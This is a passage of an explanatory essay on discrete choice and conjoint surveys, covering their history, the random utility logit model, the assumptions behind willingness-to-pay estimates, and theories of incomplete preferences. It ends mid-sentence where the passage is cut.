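# Discrete-choice and conjoint surveys: what they assume about people's preferences

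## What choice surveys are and where they came from

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose one of several described options, while the researcher varies the descriptions according to a plan. The researcher uses the choices to infer how much each feature matters to respondents. Conjoint analysis is a wider family of methods that estimate the value of separate features from judgements of whole products or services. Some of these methods ask for ratings or rankings instead of choices. Economists, transport planners, health researchers and market researchers all use such surveys, often to estimate the value of something that has no price of its own, such as 15 minutes of time or a milder side effect.

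### One question, taken apart

Suppose a researcher asks a commuter in a survey whether they would choose Route A, which takes 30 minutes and costs $4, or Route B, which takes 45 minutes and costs $2.

Travel time and price are the *attributes* of the routes, and the values they take (30 or 45 minutes, $2 or $4) are the *levels*. The two routes make up the *choice set*. If the commuter picks A, she pays $2 more to save 15 minutes, so an hour of travel time is worth at least $8 to her. In the next question, route A costs $6 and everything else stays the same. She now picks B, declining to pay $4 more to save 15 minutes, so an hour is worth at most $16 to her. Her *willingness to pay* for faster travel, the amount of money that exactly offsets the change in time, is therefore between $8 and $16 an hour, and further questions with other levels would narrow this range. Real answers are noisier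 than this, so researchers usually pool the answers of several hundred people and fit a statistical model that includes a random element in each choice.

In doing this arithmetic, researchers assume that the commuter had a ranking of the two routes when she read the question, or could form one on the spot, and that her answer reflects it. That is plausible for two ways to work, but less so when a respondent is choosing between two cancer treatments, one of which offers more years and worse nausea, and has never had to think about either.

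The question is a *forced choice* because she must name A or B. Many surveys add an *opt-out*, an answer such as "neither" or "I would stay with my present route". A researcher who wants to know how many people would take up a new screening programme needs an opt-out, because people can decline screening. Health researchers often leave it out when they think going untreated is not a realistic option for the patient. The researcher's decision determines which answers are available to a respondent who cannot choose between A and B.

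Even this small survey needs a design. Three travel times and three prices give nine possible routes and 36 pairs of routes. In 27 of those pairs, one route is at least as good on both time and price and better on at least one, so the answer doesn't show how people trade time against money. Only the other nine pairs, where one route is faster and the other is cheaper, can show that. With more attributes, there are soon too many combinations for one person to consider, so researchers use statistical rules to choose a fraction of them that still lets them separate the effects of different attributes.

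The answers to such questions are *stated preferences*. *Revealed preferences* are what a researcher infers from choices people make in real life, such as which road they drive or which insurance they buy. Economists have traditionally trusted real choices more because the chooser has to live with them. But real choices only cover options that exist. If the only toll road in a city saves 15 minutes for $2, traffic counts can at best indicate what share of drivers value an hour at more than $8. They can't show whether those drivers value it at $9 or $40. In a survey, researchers can set the toll at any level and describe a road that nobody has built. In health care, there are often no real choices to study, which Soekhai (2021), in *Choice Modelling in Health*, gives as the reason stated-preference methods are more common there.

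### What the answers are used for

In transport, choice surveys are mainly used to estimate the value of travel time, the number in the commuter's example. A government considering a bypass can estimate how many hours drivers would save, but it needs a price per hour to compare those hours with the cost of construction. Choice surveys are one way to get that price.

Health researchers use the method for more varied purposes. Some use it to find out what risks or discomforts patients would accept for a given benefit. The review *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, for example, covers 18 choice experiments on that disease alone, 14 of them published after 2020. Others use it to value aspects of care that clinical measures miss. Sabin, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Stated preferences in the Iranian health system*, mention dignity, autonomy and waiting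 times. The studies they reviewed also include surveys of health workers about workload and promotion.

A third use is more technical and probably more consequential. Agencies that decide which treatments to fund want to compare a drug that lengthens life with one that relieves pain, so they need a score for every state of health. *Japanese value set for the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy Eight Dimension* shows how to derive these scores from choices. The questionnaire describes a cancer patient's life on eight dimensions, including pain, fatigue, nausea and worry, each with five levels, which makes 390,625 possible states. The researchers added a ninth attribute, survival for 1, 2, 5 or 10 years, and drew up 800 pairs of lives for respondents to choose between. To keep the task manageable, they let only five of the nine attributes differ within a pair. Because survival is one of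 the attributes, they can express the value of the others in years of life, such as how many years people would give up to be rid of severe pain. Wang, Rowen and Brazier (2023), in *Discrete choice experiments in health state valuation*, found enough studies of this kind from June 2018 to November 2022 alone to fill a systematic review.

Firms use choice surveys to decide what to make and what to charge. A phone maker can find out whether buyers will pay for more memory before it starts making the larger model. Once it has a value for each level of each attribute, it can add those values up for phones that don't exist yet and estimate their share of the market. *Patients' Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Solid Forms of Oral Medications* applies the same approach to pills, treating each pill as a bundle of size, shape, colour, form and price, and using the choices of Polish outpatients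 to put a value on each attribute.

### From psychology to economics

Psychologists were measuring preference by comparison long before any of these uses. In "A law of comparative judgment" (1927), Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that the impression an object makes on a person varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next. If the typical values of two objects are close together, the person will sometimes rank one higher and sometimes the other, and the proportions indicate how far apart the values are. In 1959 Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived a closely related model from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available.

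Separately, researchers studied when it makes sense to speak of the worth of a single feature. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and Luce with the statistician John Tukey in 1964, worked out the conditions under which giving each feature a number and adding the numbers reproduces a person's ranking of whole objects. Luce and Tukey called this conjoint measurement. Paul Green and Vithala Rao applied the idea to marketing in 1971, and consumers were soon sorting and rating cards that described imaginary products. The theory Green and Rao borrowed was about rankings, and it did not explain why the same person might choose differently on another day.

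Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, came to discrete choice by studying the demand for transport. Economists at the time had a theory of how much of a good people buy when its price changes, but hardly any theory of either-or choices, such as whether to take the bus. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden 2002), he recalls how he got round this in the mid-1960s. People differ in their tastes, so at any given set of fares and travel times some will prefer the bus and others the car. Raising the fare moves the point in the distribution of tastes at which people switch between the two. The share of people who choose the bus therefore depends in a predictable way on the attributes of bus and car, even though nobody can predict what a particular person will do. To estimate this from data, he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak and developed the multinomial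 logit model, which is still the usual starting point for analysing choice surveys. He received half of the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for this work, "for his development of theory and methods for analyzing discrete choice" (Nobel page, *Daniel L. McFadden*).

### The BART forecast

The model owes a good deal of its reputation to a test on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway that was under construction around San Francisco in about 1970. Planners at the time forecast travel with gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that the traffic between two zones grows with the number of people and jobs in them and shrinks with the travel time. Such models are of little help in forecasting the use of a kind of transport that the city does not yet have. McFadden proposed to model individual travellers instead, and his team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel."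 He looked for a hard test of this approach and chose BART.

The team surveyed travellers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and fitted the model to the journeys people were already making. It could then enter BART as one more option with its own travel time, cost, waiting time and walk to the station, and let the weights that people had put on those attributes when choosing among cars and buses produce a forecast. In 1975, with the trains running, the researchers interviewed the same people again. These are the shares of journeys to work that McFadden reports:

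| Way of travelling to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted minus actual, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART initially projected 258,500 riders for 1975 but carried 131,400. Compared with these forecasts, 6.3 percent looks very accurate.

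The forecasts in the other rows were less accurate. The model overestimated bus use by about a fifth and underestimated driving alone by four percentage points. McFadden himself wrote that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport, and so had underestimated how much BART would depend on people reaching it by car or bus. I would call this a good forecast that was lucky to come so close on BART, though a single forecast of one railway may be too little to judge by.

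The model was estimated from journeys people had actually made, so its forecast rested on revealed preferences. Its success is evidence that the weights people put on time and money can carry over to an option they have never seen, but not that their answers about imaginary options predict what they do. McFadden says that well-structured hypothetical questions have since greatly improved forecasts for innovative products, though he gives no figures in that account.

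### Designed surveys, and a quarrel over a name

The modern discrete choice experiment combines McFadden's logit model with the constructed options that marketers used in conjoint studies. Sabin and colleagues trace it to two papers by Jordan Louviere, one with David Hensher in 1982 and one with George Woodworth in 1983, which came out of transport and market research. They also name a theoretical predecessor, Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 argument that people value goods for their characteristics. Respondents in these experiments chose one option instead of rating them all, and researchers could fit a logit model directly to the choices.

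Health economists adopted the method in the early 1990s. They already used contingent valuation, in which respondents state how much they would pay for a whole programme, and the time trade-off, in which respondents state how many years of life they would give up to live the rest in better health. According to Soekhai, choice experiments were attractive because they valued each characteristic separately, included outcomes other than health, and cost less. Louviere and Lancsar (2009), in *Choice experiments in health*, date the rapid growth of the literature from the mid-1990s and judge that few of the health applications up to then had been "best practice", partly because best practice kept changing.

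In America, market researchers mostly call the same kind of survey "choice-based conjoint analysis". Louviere and several of his colleagues object to this, and Lancsar and Louviere wrote a whole paper on the distinction in 2008. They argue, roughly, that conjoint measurement is mathematics for decomposing a ranking and doesn't explain how people choose. When a respondent gives a product 7 out of 10, no theory establishes what the 7 means or whether it means the same as her neighbour's 7. A discrete choice experiment, on their account, starts from random utility theory, in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of a systematic part and a random part. This theory of behaviour can be tested and shown to be wrong. It also links the answers to welfare economics, which justifies reading a ratio of two coefficients as an amount of money.

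The objection seems right about ratings. Applied to choice-based conjoint, it is mostly about the method's origins, since the respondent sees the same screen as in a discrete choice experiment and the analyst often fits the same model. The terminology is not settled either. Sabin and colleagues describe discrete choice experiments as a type of choice-based conjoint analysis, without comment. The dispute tends to obscure a practical difference between the older rating tasks and the newer choice tasks. Respondents who rate two products can report a tie by giving both a 7. Whatever the move to choices gained in theory, it took that option away.

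### How much the method is used now

In health alone, Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, found 1,279 papers published between 2018 and 2023 that met their criteria. That is more than 200 a year, with a marked increase in papers from Asia and Africa. They call the method the most common one for quantifying preferences among patients, the public and health professionals. Loria-Rebolledo, Watson and colleagues, in a parallel review titled *Over 30 Years of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Health Economics*, had found 1,560 papers for 2018 to 2024 and were still extracting data from them when they described the growth as "near exponential". Patients' preferences were the most common subject.

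Most of these surveys now run online and are typically modest in size. The median sample was 401 people, and 83 percent of studies showed two options at a time, according to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of an earlier review that is also a chapter of Soekhai's thesis. The 30 Iranian studies that Sabin and colleagues reviewed used an average of six attributes and eleven questions per respondent.

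Checking has not increased as choice surveys have become more common. Nouwens and colleagues complain that researchers too often overlook validity tests, and Loria-Rebolledo and colleagues found that fewer studies than before used interviews or other qualitative work to decide which attributes to show. Sabin and colleagues found that only two of the 30 Iranian studies included an opt-out.

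## How the standard model turns choices into preferences

The usual tool for analysing a choice survey is the *random utility model*. According to *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* (Hess, Daly and Batley, 2018), analysts have used it for more than 40 years, mainly to forecast behaviour and to value things. Both uses rest on a few lines of algebra, which the commuter's two routes can illustrate. Route A again takes 30 minutes and costs 4, and route B takes 45 minutes and costs 2, but prices are now in euros.

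### From utilities to probabilities

Write U(A) for the utility of route A. The model splits it into two parts:

U(A) = V(A) + e(A)

V(A) is the systematic part, which depends on the attributes in the description. The random term e(A) stands for everything else that affects the choice, such as a dislike of one roundabout, a misread price or a passing mood. In the simplest version, V is a weighted sum of the attributes. Suppose each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.10 and each euro lowers it by 0.50:

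V = −0.10 × minutes − 0.50 × euros

Route A then has V = −3.0 − 2.0 = −5.0, and route B has V = −4.5 − 1.0 = −5.5. Only the difference between the two values matters, because adding the same number to both would not change any choice.

The commuter picks A if U(A) is larger than U(B). Since V(A) − V(B) is 0.5, she picks B only if its random term, e(B), exceeds A's, e(A), by more than 0.5. To calculate how often that happens, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the random terms.

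The logit model assumes that the terms are independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a standard Gumbel term falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Fix A's random term at some value t. Route A wins if B's term is below t + 0.5, which has probability exp(−exp(−(t + 0.5))). It remains to average this over all values of t, weighting each by the Gumbel density, exp(−t) × exp(−exp(−t)). Substituting z = exp(−t) turns the average into the integral of exp(−z × (1 + exp(−0.5))) from zero to infinity, which equals

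P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62

With more than two options, the same steps give the general logit formula: the probability of choosing an option is exp(V) for that option divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options. The Gumbel distribution is attractive mainly because it gives this short formula. If the analyst assumes normally distributed terms instead, they get the *probit model*. With more than a few options, its probabilities require multiple integrals that only a computer can approximate.

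The 0.62 can be read in two ways. Every commuter may waver and pick A on 62 days out of 100, or 62 percent of commuters may always pick A and the rest always pick B. The psychologists Thurstone and Luce treated choice itself as random. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. He later argued that the two readings are formally equivalent, and they are for forecasting how many people will use a road, but they describe individuals differently. Hess and colleagues add that it is often impossible to tell how much of the randomness comes from the respondent and how much from the analyst. For example, the data can look the same whether a respondent misperceives a price or an analyst records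 it wrongly.

### From answers to coefficients, and then to money

So far the example has started with the coefficients and worked out the answers. A researcher has to go the other way. If 62 percent of respondents choose A, the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.62/0.38), is about 0.5, and this estimates the gap in V. Call the loss from a minute b and the loss from a euro c. Route A saves 15 minutes and costs 2 euros more, so

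15b − 2c = 0.5

Many pairs of b and c satisfy this equation, so the researcher asks a second question, in which route A costs 6 euros. Suppose 38 percent now choose it. The log-odds are −0.5 and the price gap is 4 euros, so 15b − 4c = −0.5. Subtracting one equation from the other gives c = 0.50, and then b = 0.10. Real surveys have many more questions and the shares never fit exactly, so a computer searches for the coefficients under which the recorded answers are most probable. Statisticians call this *maximum likelihood estimation*.

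Willingness to pay is the ratio of the two coefficients. Each minute lowers utility by 0.10 units and each euro lowers it by 0.50, so a minute is worth 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 euros and an hour is worth 12 euros. If a bypass saves 10,000 commuters 15 minutes each, a transport ministry can value the saving at 30,000 euros a day.

At 12 euros an hour, the 15 minutes that route A saves are worth 3 euros. Route A costs only 2 euros more, so it has an advantage of 1 euro, which corresponds to the 0.5 gap in utility. If B's price falls to 1 euro, the advantage disappears and the model predicts an even split. The willingness to pay is therefore the price difference at which respondents split evenly. Much of the argument about these surveys is about what an even split means.

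In 1931, long before choice surveys existed, Thurstone proposed asking people directly for the point at which they are indifferent between two options. He would offer a choice between eight hats with eight pairs of shoes and six hats with some other number of pairs, and let the respondent fill in the number that made the bundles equally good. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) recounts that the economists Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected that such comparisons don't determine the point of indifference well. Choice surveys don't ask for that point, so the analyst needs the model to infer it from choices on either side.

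### Scale

If both coefficients double, to −0.20 per minute and −1.00 per euro, the routes have V = −10 and V = −11. The gap grows to 1.0, and the probability of choosing A rises from 0.62 to 0.73. An hour is still worth 12 euros, because the ratio of the coefficients is unchanged. Doubling them raises the *scale*, which is the size of the systematic utilities relative to the random term. Choices become more predictable as the scale rises. At a scale of zero, each route is chosen with probability 0.5, and as the scale grows without limit, the probability of choosing the route with the higher V approaches 1.

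The variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* implies that, with the original coefficients, the random part of the comparison between the two routes has a standard deviation of about 3.6 euros when converted to money. Route A's systematic advantage is only 1 euro, which is why 38 percent still choose B. Doubling the coefficients reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 euros but leaves the advantage at 1 euro.

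An analyst can't tell from the data whether the coefficients are large or the noise is small. Bierlaire explains in *Choice with multiple alternatives* that an analyst can estimate only the product of the scale and each coefficient, and so normally sets the scale to 1. Suppose a survey finds that coefficients for older respondents are half the size of those for younger ones. The older group may care half as much about time and money, or may care just as much but answer twice as erratically. Comparing the raw coefficients can't show which is true, but the scale cancels out of willingness to pay.

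### What each step assumes

The derivation relies on six assumptions about the people who answer. Researchers rarely list them together, and they do different work.

| Assumption | Definition | Step that needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them | Writing the utility of each option as a single number |
| Transitivity | A person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | The same step, since numbers cannot run in a circle |
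| Continuity | Enough of another attribute can make up for a loss in any attribute | Dividing one coefficient by another to get a price |
| More of a good thing is better | With everything else equal, people prefer more of a desirable attribute and less of an undesirable one | Interpreting the signs of the coefficients, and using the price coefficient as the value of money |
| Stability across tasks | The same coefficients, and in the plain model the same scale, apply to all of a person's answers | Combining the answers to different questions in one estimate |
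| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The odds between two options do not depend on which other options are on offer | Using the logit formula for three or more options, or to predict one pair from other pairs |

The model assumes completeness from its first line, where the analyst writes U(A) and U(B) as numbers, because either one number is larger or the two are equal. As *Testing Preference Axioms in Discrete Choice experiments* (Hougaard, Tjur and Østerdal, 2006) points out, preferences in this model are complete and transitive by construction. Adding a random term doesn't change this. According to Hess and colleagues, a person's ordering of the options may vary from one moment to the next, but it is fully defined at any one moment.

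The random term adds a stronger assumption. Because the Gumbel distribution is continuous, an exact tie between U(A) and U(B) has probability zero, and the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to one. The respondent in the model is therefore always ready to name one option as preferred when asked. This property, *decisiveness*, is stronger than completeness, which allows ties. The two are easy to confuse. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logit model for comparisons of chatbot answers, and the condition it lists as completeness doesn't allow ties.

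Calculating a willingness to pay requires complete preferences, although Hougaard and colleagues call completeness "more or less a matter of taste". They argue, correctly, that even if a person ranks only some pairs of options, an analyst can assign numbers so that a preferred option always gets the higher one, provided the person's strict preferences never form a cycle. Such numbers are enough to check whether she avoids options she considers worse. But they also order the pairs she doesn't rank, and usually many different sets of numbers would do equally well. Two options with the same number need not be equally good to her. The 12 euros an hour comes from the point where two utilities are equal, so equality has to mean indifference, and that requires completeness.

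Continuity matters when the analyst divides the time coefficient by the cost coefficient to estimate the value of time. A commuter might always take the faster route, whatever it costs. If the survey's smallest time saving is 15 minutes and its largest price gap is 4 euros, her answers are compatible with any value above 16 euros an hour, but also with no amount of money being enough to compensate her for a slower trip. Pooling her answers with everyone else's raises the average, and the analyst reports an amount that would compensate a typical traveller, although there may be no such amount for her.

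The logit formula works with coefficients of either sign. The assumption that more of a good thing is better comes in when the analyst interprets them. If the price coefficient were positive, people would appear to enjoy paying, and the willingness to pay for a shorter journey would be negative. Hess and colleagues rule out a positive effect of price unless price mostly stands in for quality, as it might for wine. The plain logit model also gives the random term the same spread in an obvious comparison as in a difficult one. If the alternative to route A takes 45 minutes and costs the same 4 euros, the gap in V is only 1.5, and the model predicts that 18 percent of people will pick the slower route, though nobody who reads the question has a reason to.

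The analyst can combine the two equations for b and c only if the commuter's preferences are stable. If she cared more about money by the second question, the equations would describe two different sets of preferences, and solving them together would give coefficients that match neither. Alwosheel, in *Trustworthy and Explainable Artificial Neural Networks for Choice Behaviour Analysis*, says that most discrete choice models assume people make deliberate trade-offs using a stable function. The assumption about scale is easier to relax. Hougaard and colleagues suggest letting the spread of the random term change from question to question. If it shrinks, respondents are learning, and if it later grows, they are getting tired.

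### The red bus and the blue bus

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has caused the most trouble in practice. In the logit formula, every option's probability has the same denominator, so the ratio of any two probabilities is exp(V) for one option divided by exp(V) for the other, and the other options in the choice set do not affect it.

The best-known counterexample, which appears in TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* and many other places, has travellers choosing between a car and a blue bus. Half of them take the bus. The bus company then adds a second service that is identical except that its buses are red. We would expect car drivers to keep driving and bus passengers to split evenly between the colours, giving shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent. But the logit model must keep the odds between car and blue bus at one to one. Since the two buses are equally good, it predicts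 that each option gets a third, which means that a sixth of all travellers switch from car to bus.

According to Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, having two identical buses to choose from is worth more in a logit model than having one, by ln 2 divided by the scale of the choice between the buses. In the plain model that scale is 1, so the bonus is 0.69 units of utility. With the commuter's coefficient of −0.10 per minute, painting some of the buses red would be as good as making the trip seven minutes shorter. This error arises because the model draws a separate random term for the red bus, and the better of two independent draws is on average higher than a single draw. But whatever makes people like or dislike the blue bus applies to the red one too. The *nested logit model* puts similar options in a group and allows their random terms to be correlated. As those terms become identical, the bonus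 shrinks to zero.

Debreu raised this objection in 1960, soon after Luce had proposed the axiom. Analysts have kept using the plain logit model partly because, when the axiom holds, they can estimate coefficients using only people who chose one of two particular options, which makes samples cheaper. In 1984, Jerry Hausman and McFadden developed a test of the axiom that estimates the coefficients with all the options and again with only some of them, then checks whether they change systematically.

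The problem also affects surveys with two options per question, the common design in health research, because the property ties together the answers about different pairs. Suppose 70 percent of respondents choose A over B and 70 percent choose B over C. The logit model multiplies the odds and predicts that 16 percent will choose C over A. Random utility models in general allow a much higher share. For three options, Hess and colleagues state the condition that the shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to between 1 and 2. Up to 60 percent could therefore choose C over A without any respondent having a circular preference, because different people's rankings can combine to form a cycle in the majority choices. The general model also imposes *regularity*, which means that a new option can draw people away from an existing one but can never make it more popular.

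### What happens to hesitation

In the earlier case where route B costs 1 euro, both routes have V = −5.0, so the model predicts that half the respondents will choose each. Three different groups would produce this result. In the first, everyone has weighed 15 minutes against 3 euros and found them equal. In the second, everyone has tried to weigh them and can't say whether one matters more or they matter equally, but has to choose anyway. In the third, nobody has read the question. An analyst who sees only the choices would find a 50–50 split in each group and calculate a utility difference of zero.

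Hougaard and colleagues make this point formally. Inability to compare the options would appear in the model as a large random term, and similarity between them would appear as a small difference in V. Since an analyst can estimate only the ratio of the two, no number of repeated answers to the same question can separate them. They conclude that testing completeness within such a model is meaningless. This is right for forced choices, but it shows only that such data can't count against completeness. It gives no reason to think that respondents can rank every pair. To address this, they mention Adam Oliver's suggestion to offer "comparison meaningless" as a separate answer from "indifferent".

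Suppose half the respondents toss a coin in both of the questions that identified b and c. The shares choosing A move from 62 and 38 percent to 56 and 44 percent. Solving the equations again gives coefficients of about −0.05 per minute and −0.25 per euro. The coin tosses have lowered the scale, halving both coefficients, but the ratio between them is unchanged, so an hour is still worth 12 euros. This is reassuring if the 12 euros is meant to describe only the people who could answer. But the estimate would be the same if every respondent had a price for time, so it can't be used to detect that half of them had none.

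The estimated price of an hour stays the same only because the coin tossing was spread evenly across the questions. Suppose respondents find the comparison difficult only when a lot of money is involved, so half of them toss a coin when A costs 4 euros more and nobody does when it costs 2 euros more. A's share is then 62 percent at 2 euros more and 44 percent at 4 euros more, and the same algebra gives a value of about 13.40 euros an hour. The estimate rises because respondents find one kind of question difficult, even though their views of time and money have not changed.

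Letting people say "I don't know" is of limited help if the analyst then deletes those answers. The logit model permits this because, if "I don't know" is just another option, independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that removing it leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. But people are most likely to say it when two options are close, and Hougaard and colleagues consider a different model more realistic, in which a respondent names a route only if the difference in utility exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, or one euro's worth, 50 of 100 respondents comparing the original routes would choose A, 27 would choose B and 23 would be undecided. Dropping the undecided makes respondents look more certain than they are, because A's share becomes 65 percent instead of 62, and the log-odds become 0.62 instead of 0.5. This threshold model still assumes that people have a complete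 ranking, and that undecided respondents have utilities that are close together. Other models allow people to have no ranking of some pairs.

### The older axioms

Conjoint measurement, a theory from the 1960s, describes when separate values for each attribute add up to a person's ranking. Unlike the standard model, it takes the ranking as given and has no random terms. It too assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, but it lists this among its axioms, along with further conditions that a researcher can check directly against a ranking.

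The simplest condition is *single cancellation*. If the commuter prefers a 30-minute trip to a 45-minute one when both cost 2 euros, she must also prefer it when both cost 6, because the shared price cancels out. This guarantees that the levels of each attribute have a consistent order, but not that the attributes' values can be added together.

*Double cancellation* is the more demanding condition. Take three travel times (30, 45 and 60 minutes) and three prices (2, 4 and 6 euros), and suppose the commuter reports two preferences:

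- 30 minutes for 4 euros over 45 minutes for 2 euros
- 45 minutes for 6 euros over 60 minutes for 4 euros

If her ranking comes from adding a value for time to a value for price, she must also prefer 30 minutes for 6 euros to 60 minutes for 2 euros. When we add the two preferences together, the value of 45 minutes and the value of 4 euros each appear once on each side and cancel, which leaves this third preference. She will pay 2 euros more to cut the trip from 60 minutes to 45, and another 2 euros to cut it from 45 to 30, so she should pay 4 euros more to cut it from 60 to 30. A commuter who refuses, perhaps because she would never pay 4 euros extra to save time, can still have a consistent ranking, but no sum of separate values for time and price can reproduce it.

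Two further axioms concern how finely the attributes vary. *Solvability* requires, roughly, that for any change in one attribute there is a change in the other that exactly offsets it. The *Archimedean axiom* requires that no difference is infinitely large compared with another, so enough small steps add up to any large one. Together they play much the same role as continuity in the random utility model. No finite set of rankings can test either axiom directly, since a survey includes only a few price levels, so direct tests of the theory are limited to its other axioms.

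The logit model's weighted sum also assumes additivity, and it implies a version of double cancellation for probabilities. With the original coefficients, the share choosing the faster, more expensive trip should be 62 percent in each of the two listed comparisons and 73 percent in the combined one, because the two gaps of 0.5 must add up to 1.0. An analyst can test additivity by including a term that lets the value of time depend on the price. The method does not require this test, and the only sign of a poor fit is a lower estimated scale. Conjoint measurement, however, makes no allowance for error. One slip by a tired respondent violates an axiom, which is a large part of why researchers with real survey data turned to the random utility model.

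### Letting people differ

The plain logit model gives everyone the same coefficients, which is hard to believe for commuters and especially for patients. Two popular models relax this assumption. A *mixed logit model* lets the coefficients vary across people according to a distribution, such as a bell curve, whose average and spread the analyst estimates. The predicted share for an option is the average of its logit probabilities over that distribution. This average usually has no simple formula, so the computer approximates it with random draws. A *latent class model* replaces the distribution with a few groups, each with its own coefficients. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which group and estimates the group sizes together with the coefficients.

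A population could instead consist of two groups of equal size, both with the price coefficient of −0.50. People in a hurry have a time coefficient of −0.20 and value an hour at 24 euros. The others have a time coefficient of −0.03 and value an hour at 3.60 euros. In the original question, 88 percent of the hurried group and 37 percent of the others choose route A. The average is 62 percent, the same as the plain model gave with everyone at 12 euros an hour. But if A's price rises to 6 euros, the plain model predicts that 38 percent will choose A, while the two-group model predicts 45 percent. The analyst can find out which model is closer by asking more questions, especially several of each person. The difference matters to anyone setting a toll, because hardly anyone in the two-group population values an hour at about 12 euros.

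Mixing also solves most of the bus problem. Suppose half of travellers take the car with probability 0.95 and the other half take the bus with probability 0.95. Independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds within each group, but when the red bus is added, nearly all its passengers come from the group that mostly took the blue bus. The car's overall share falls from 50 to 47 percent, whereas the plain model predicts a fall to 33 percent.

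Letting coefficients vary between people can break other assumptions. If the price coefficient follows a bell curve, the model implies that some people prefer higher prices, and that people with coefficients close to zero would pay enormous amounts for any feature they value. Many analysts therefore keep the price coefficient the same for everyone or choose a distribution that keeps it negative.

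Both models still assume that preferences are complete. Each person or group has coefficients that give every option a utility, and these utilities, together with the random terms, rank every pair of options. A respondent who tosses a coin because she can't compare the options will most likely end up in a group whose coefficients are all near zero. In the model, she then cares about neither time nor money, though she may in fact care a great deal about both.

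Hess and colleagues defend random utility on the ground that it need only describe choices "as if" people maximised utility, and can predict outcomes well even when people decide in some other way. That is a good defence for traffic forecasts. It is weaker when the model is used to estimate a price meant to compensate somebody, because the price has to be right for that person, and predicting how many people choose each option does not ensure this. A richer model does not solve the problem. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that a mixed logit model can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, but all random utility models assume that each person has a complete ranking of the options at the moment of choice.

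## Preferences that do not rank every pair

Utility theorists worried about the assumption that people can rank any two options long before anyone based a survey on it. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from a short list of axioms. They asked readers to accept complete preferences only "for the moment", as Cailloux and Destercke (2017) recall in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, and conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two alternatives she prefers nor say that they are equally desirable.

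In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Robert Aumann (1962) built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that doesn't assume completeness, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that other axioms also misdescribe real life, but he could accept those as standards for how people ought to choose. He found completeness hard to accept even as a standard. This seems right, because someone who can't rank two options may have thought about them carefully, whereas someone whose preferences run in a circle has a reason to reconsider them.

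*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2020) gives a medical example. One treatment adds 20 years of life at 70 percent quality, and another adds 15 years at 90 percent. Health economists usually multiply years by quality, which gives 14 and 13.5 quality-adjusted years, so the first treatment ranks higher by half a year. This method ranks the treatments for every patient, including one who has studied both and has no preference to report.

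### Sets of utilities and sets of probabilities

A single utility number for each option can't describe such a patient's preferences, so the usual solution is to replace the utility function with a set of functions. The patient prefers x to y only if every function in the set gives x the higher value. If some functions give x the higher value and others give it to y, she can't rank them.

Take a traveller who values an hour at anything from 8 to 16 euros. For each value w in that range there is one utility function, measured in euros:

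u(route) = −(w/60) × minutes − price

Saving 15 minutes is then worth between 2 and 4 euros to her. If the fast route costs 1.50 euros more than the slow one, it ranks higher under every function, and if it costs 4.50 euros more, it ranks lower under every function. At 3 euros more, the fast route is 1 euro worse under the function with w = 8 and 1 euro better under the function with w = 16, so the routes are unrankable for her. This traveller's range is part of her preferences, whereas the commuter's range of 8 to 16 dollars in the opening example reflected what the researcher did not yet know, and more questions would have narrowed it.

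*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) traces the set-of-utilities model to Aumann, but the mathematics took decades to settle. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* (Aumann, 1964) reports that one of his theorems was false as stated, but holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of the assumption that no difference is infinitely large. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) proves that a set of utility functions can represent any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, given a mild technical condition on the prizes. Researchers can therefore drop completeness without giving up the rest of expected utility theory.

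A person can also have firm tastes and unsettled beliefs. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that had circulated since 1986, keeps one utility function but uses a set of probability distributions, Π. A person prefers x to y only if

E[u(x)] > E[u(y)] under every probability distribution in Π

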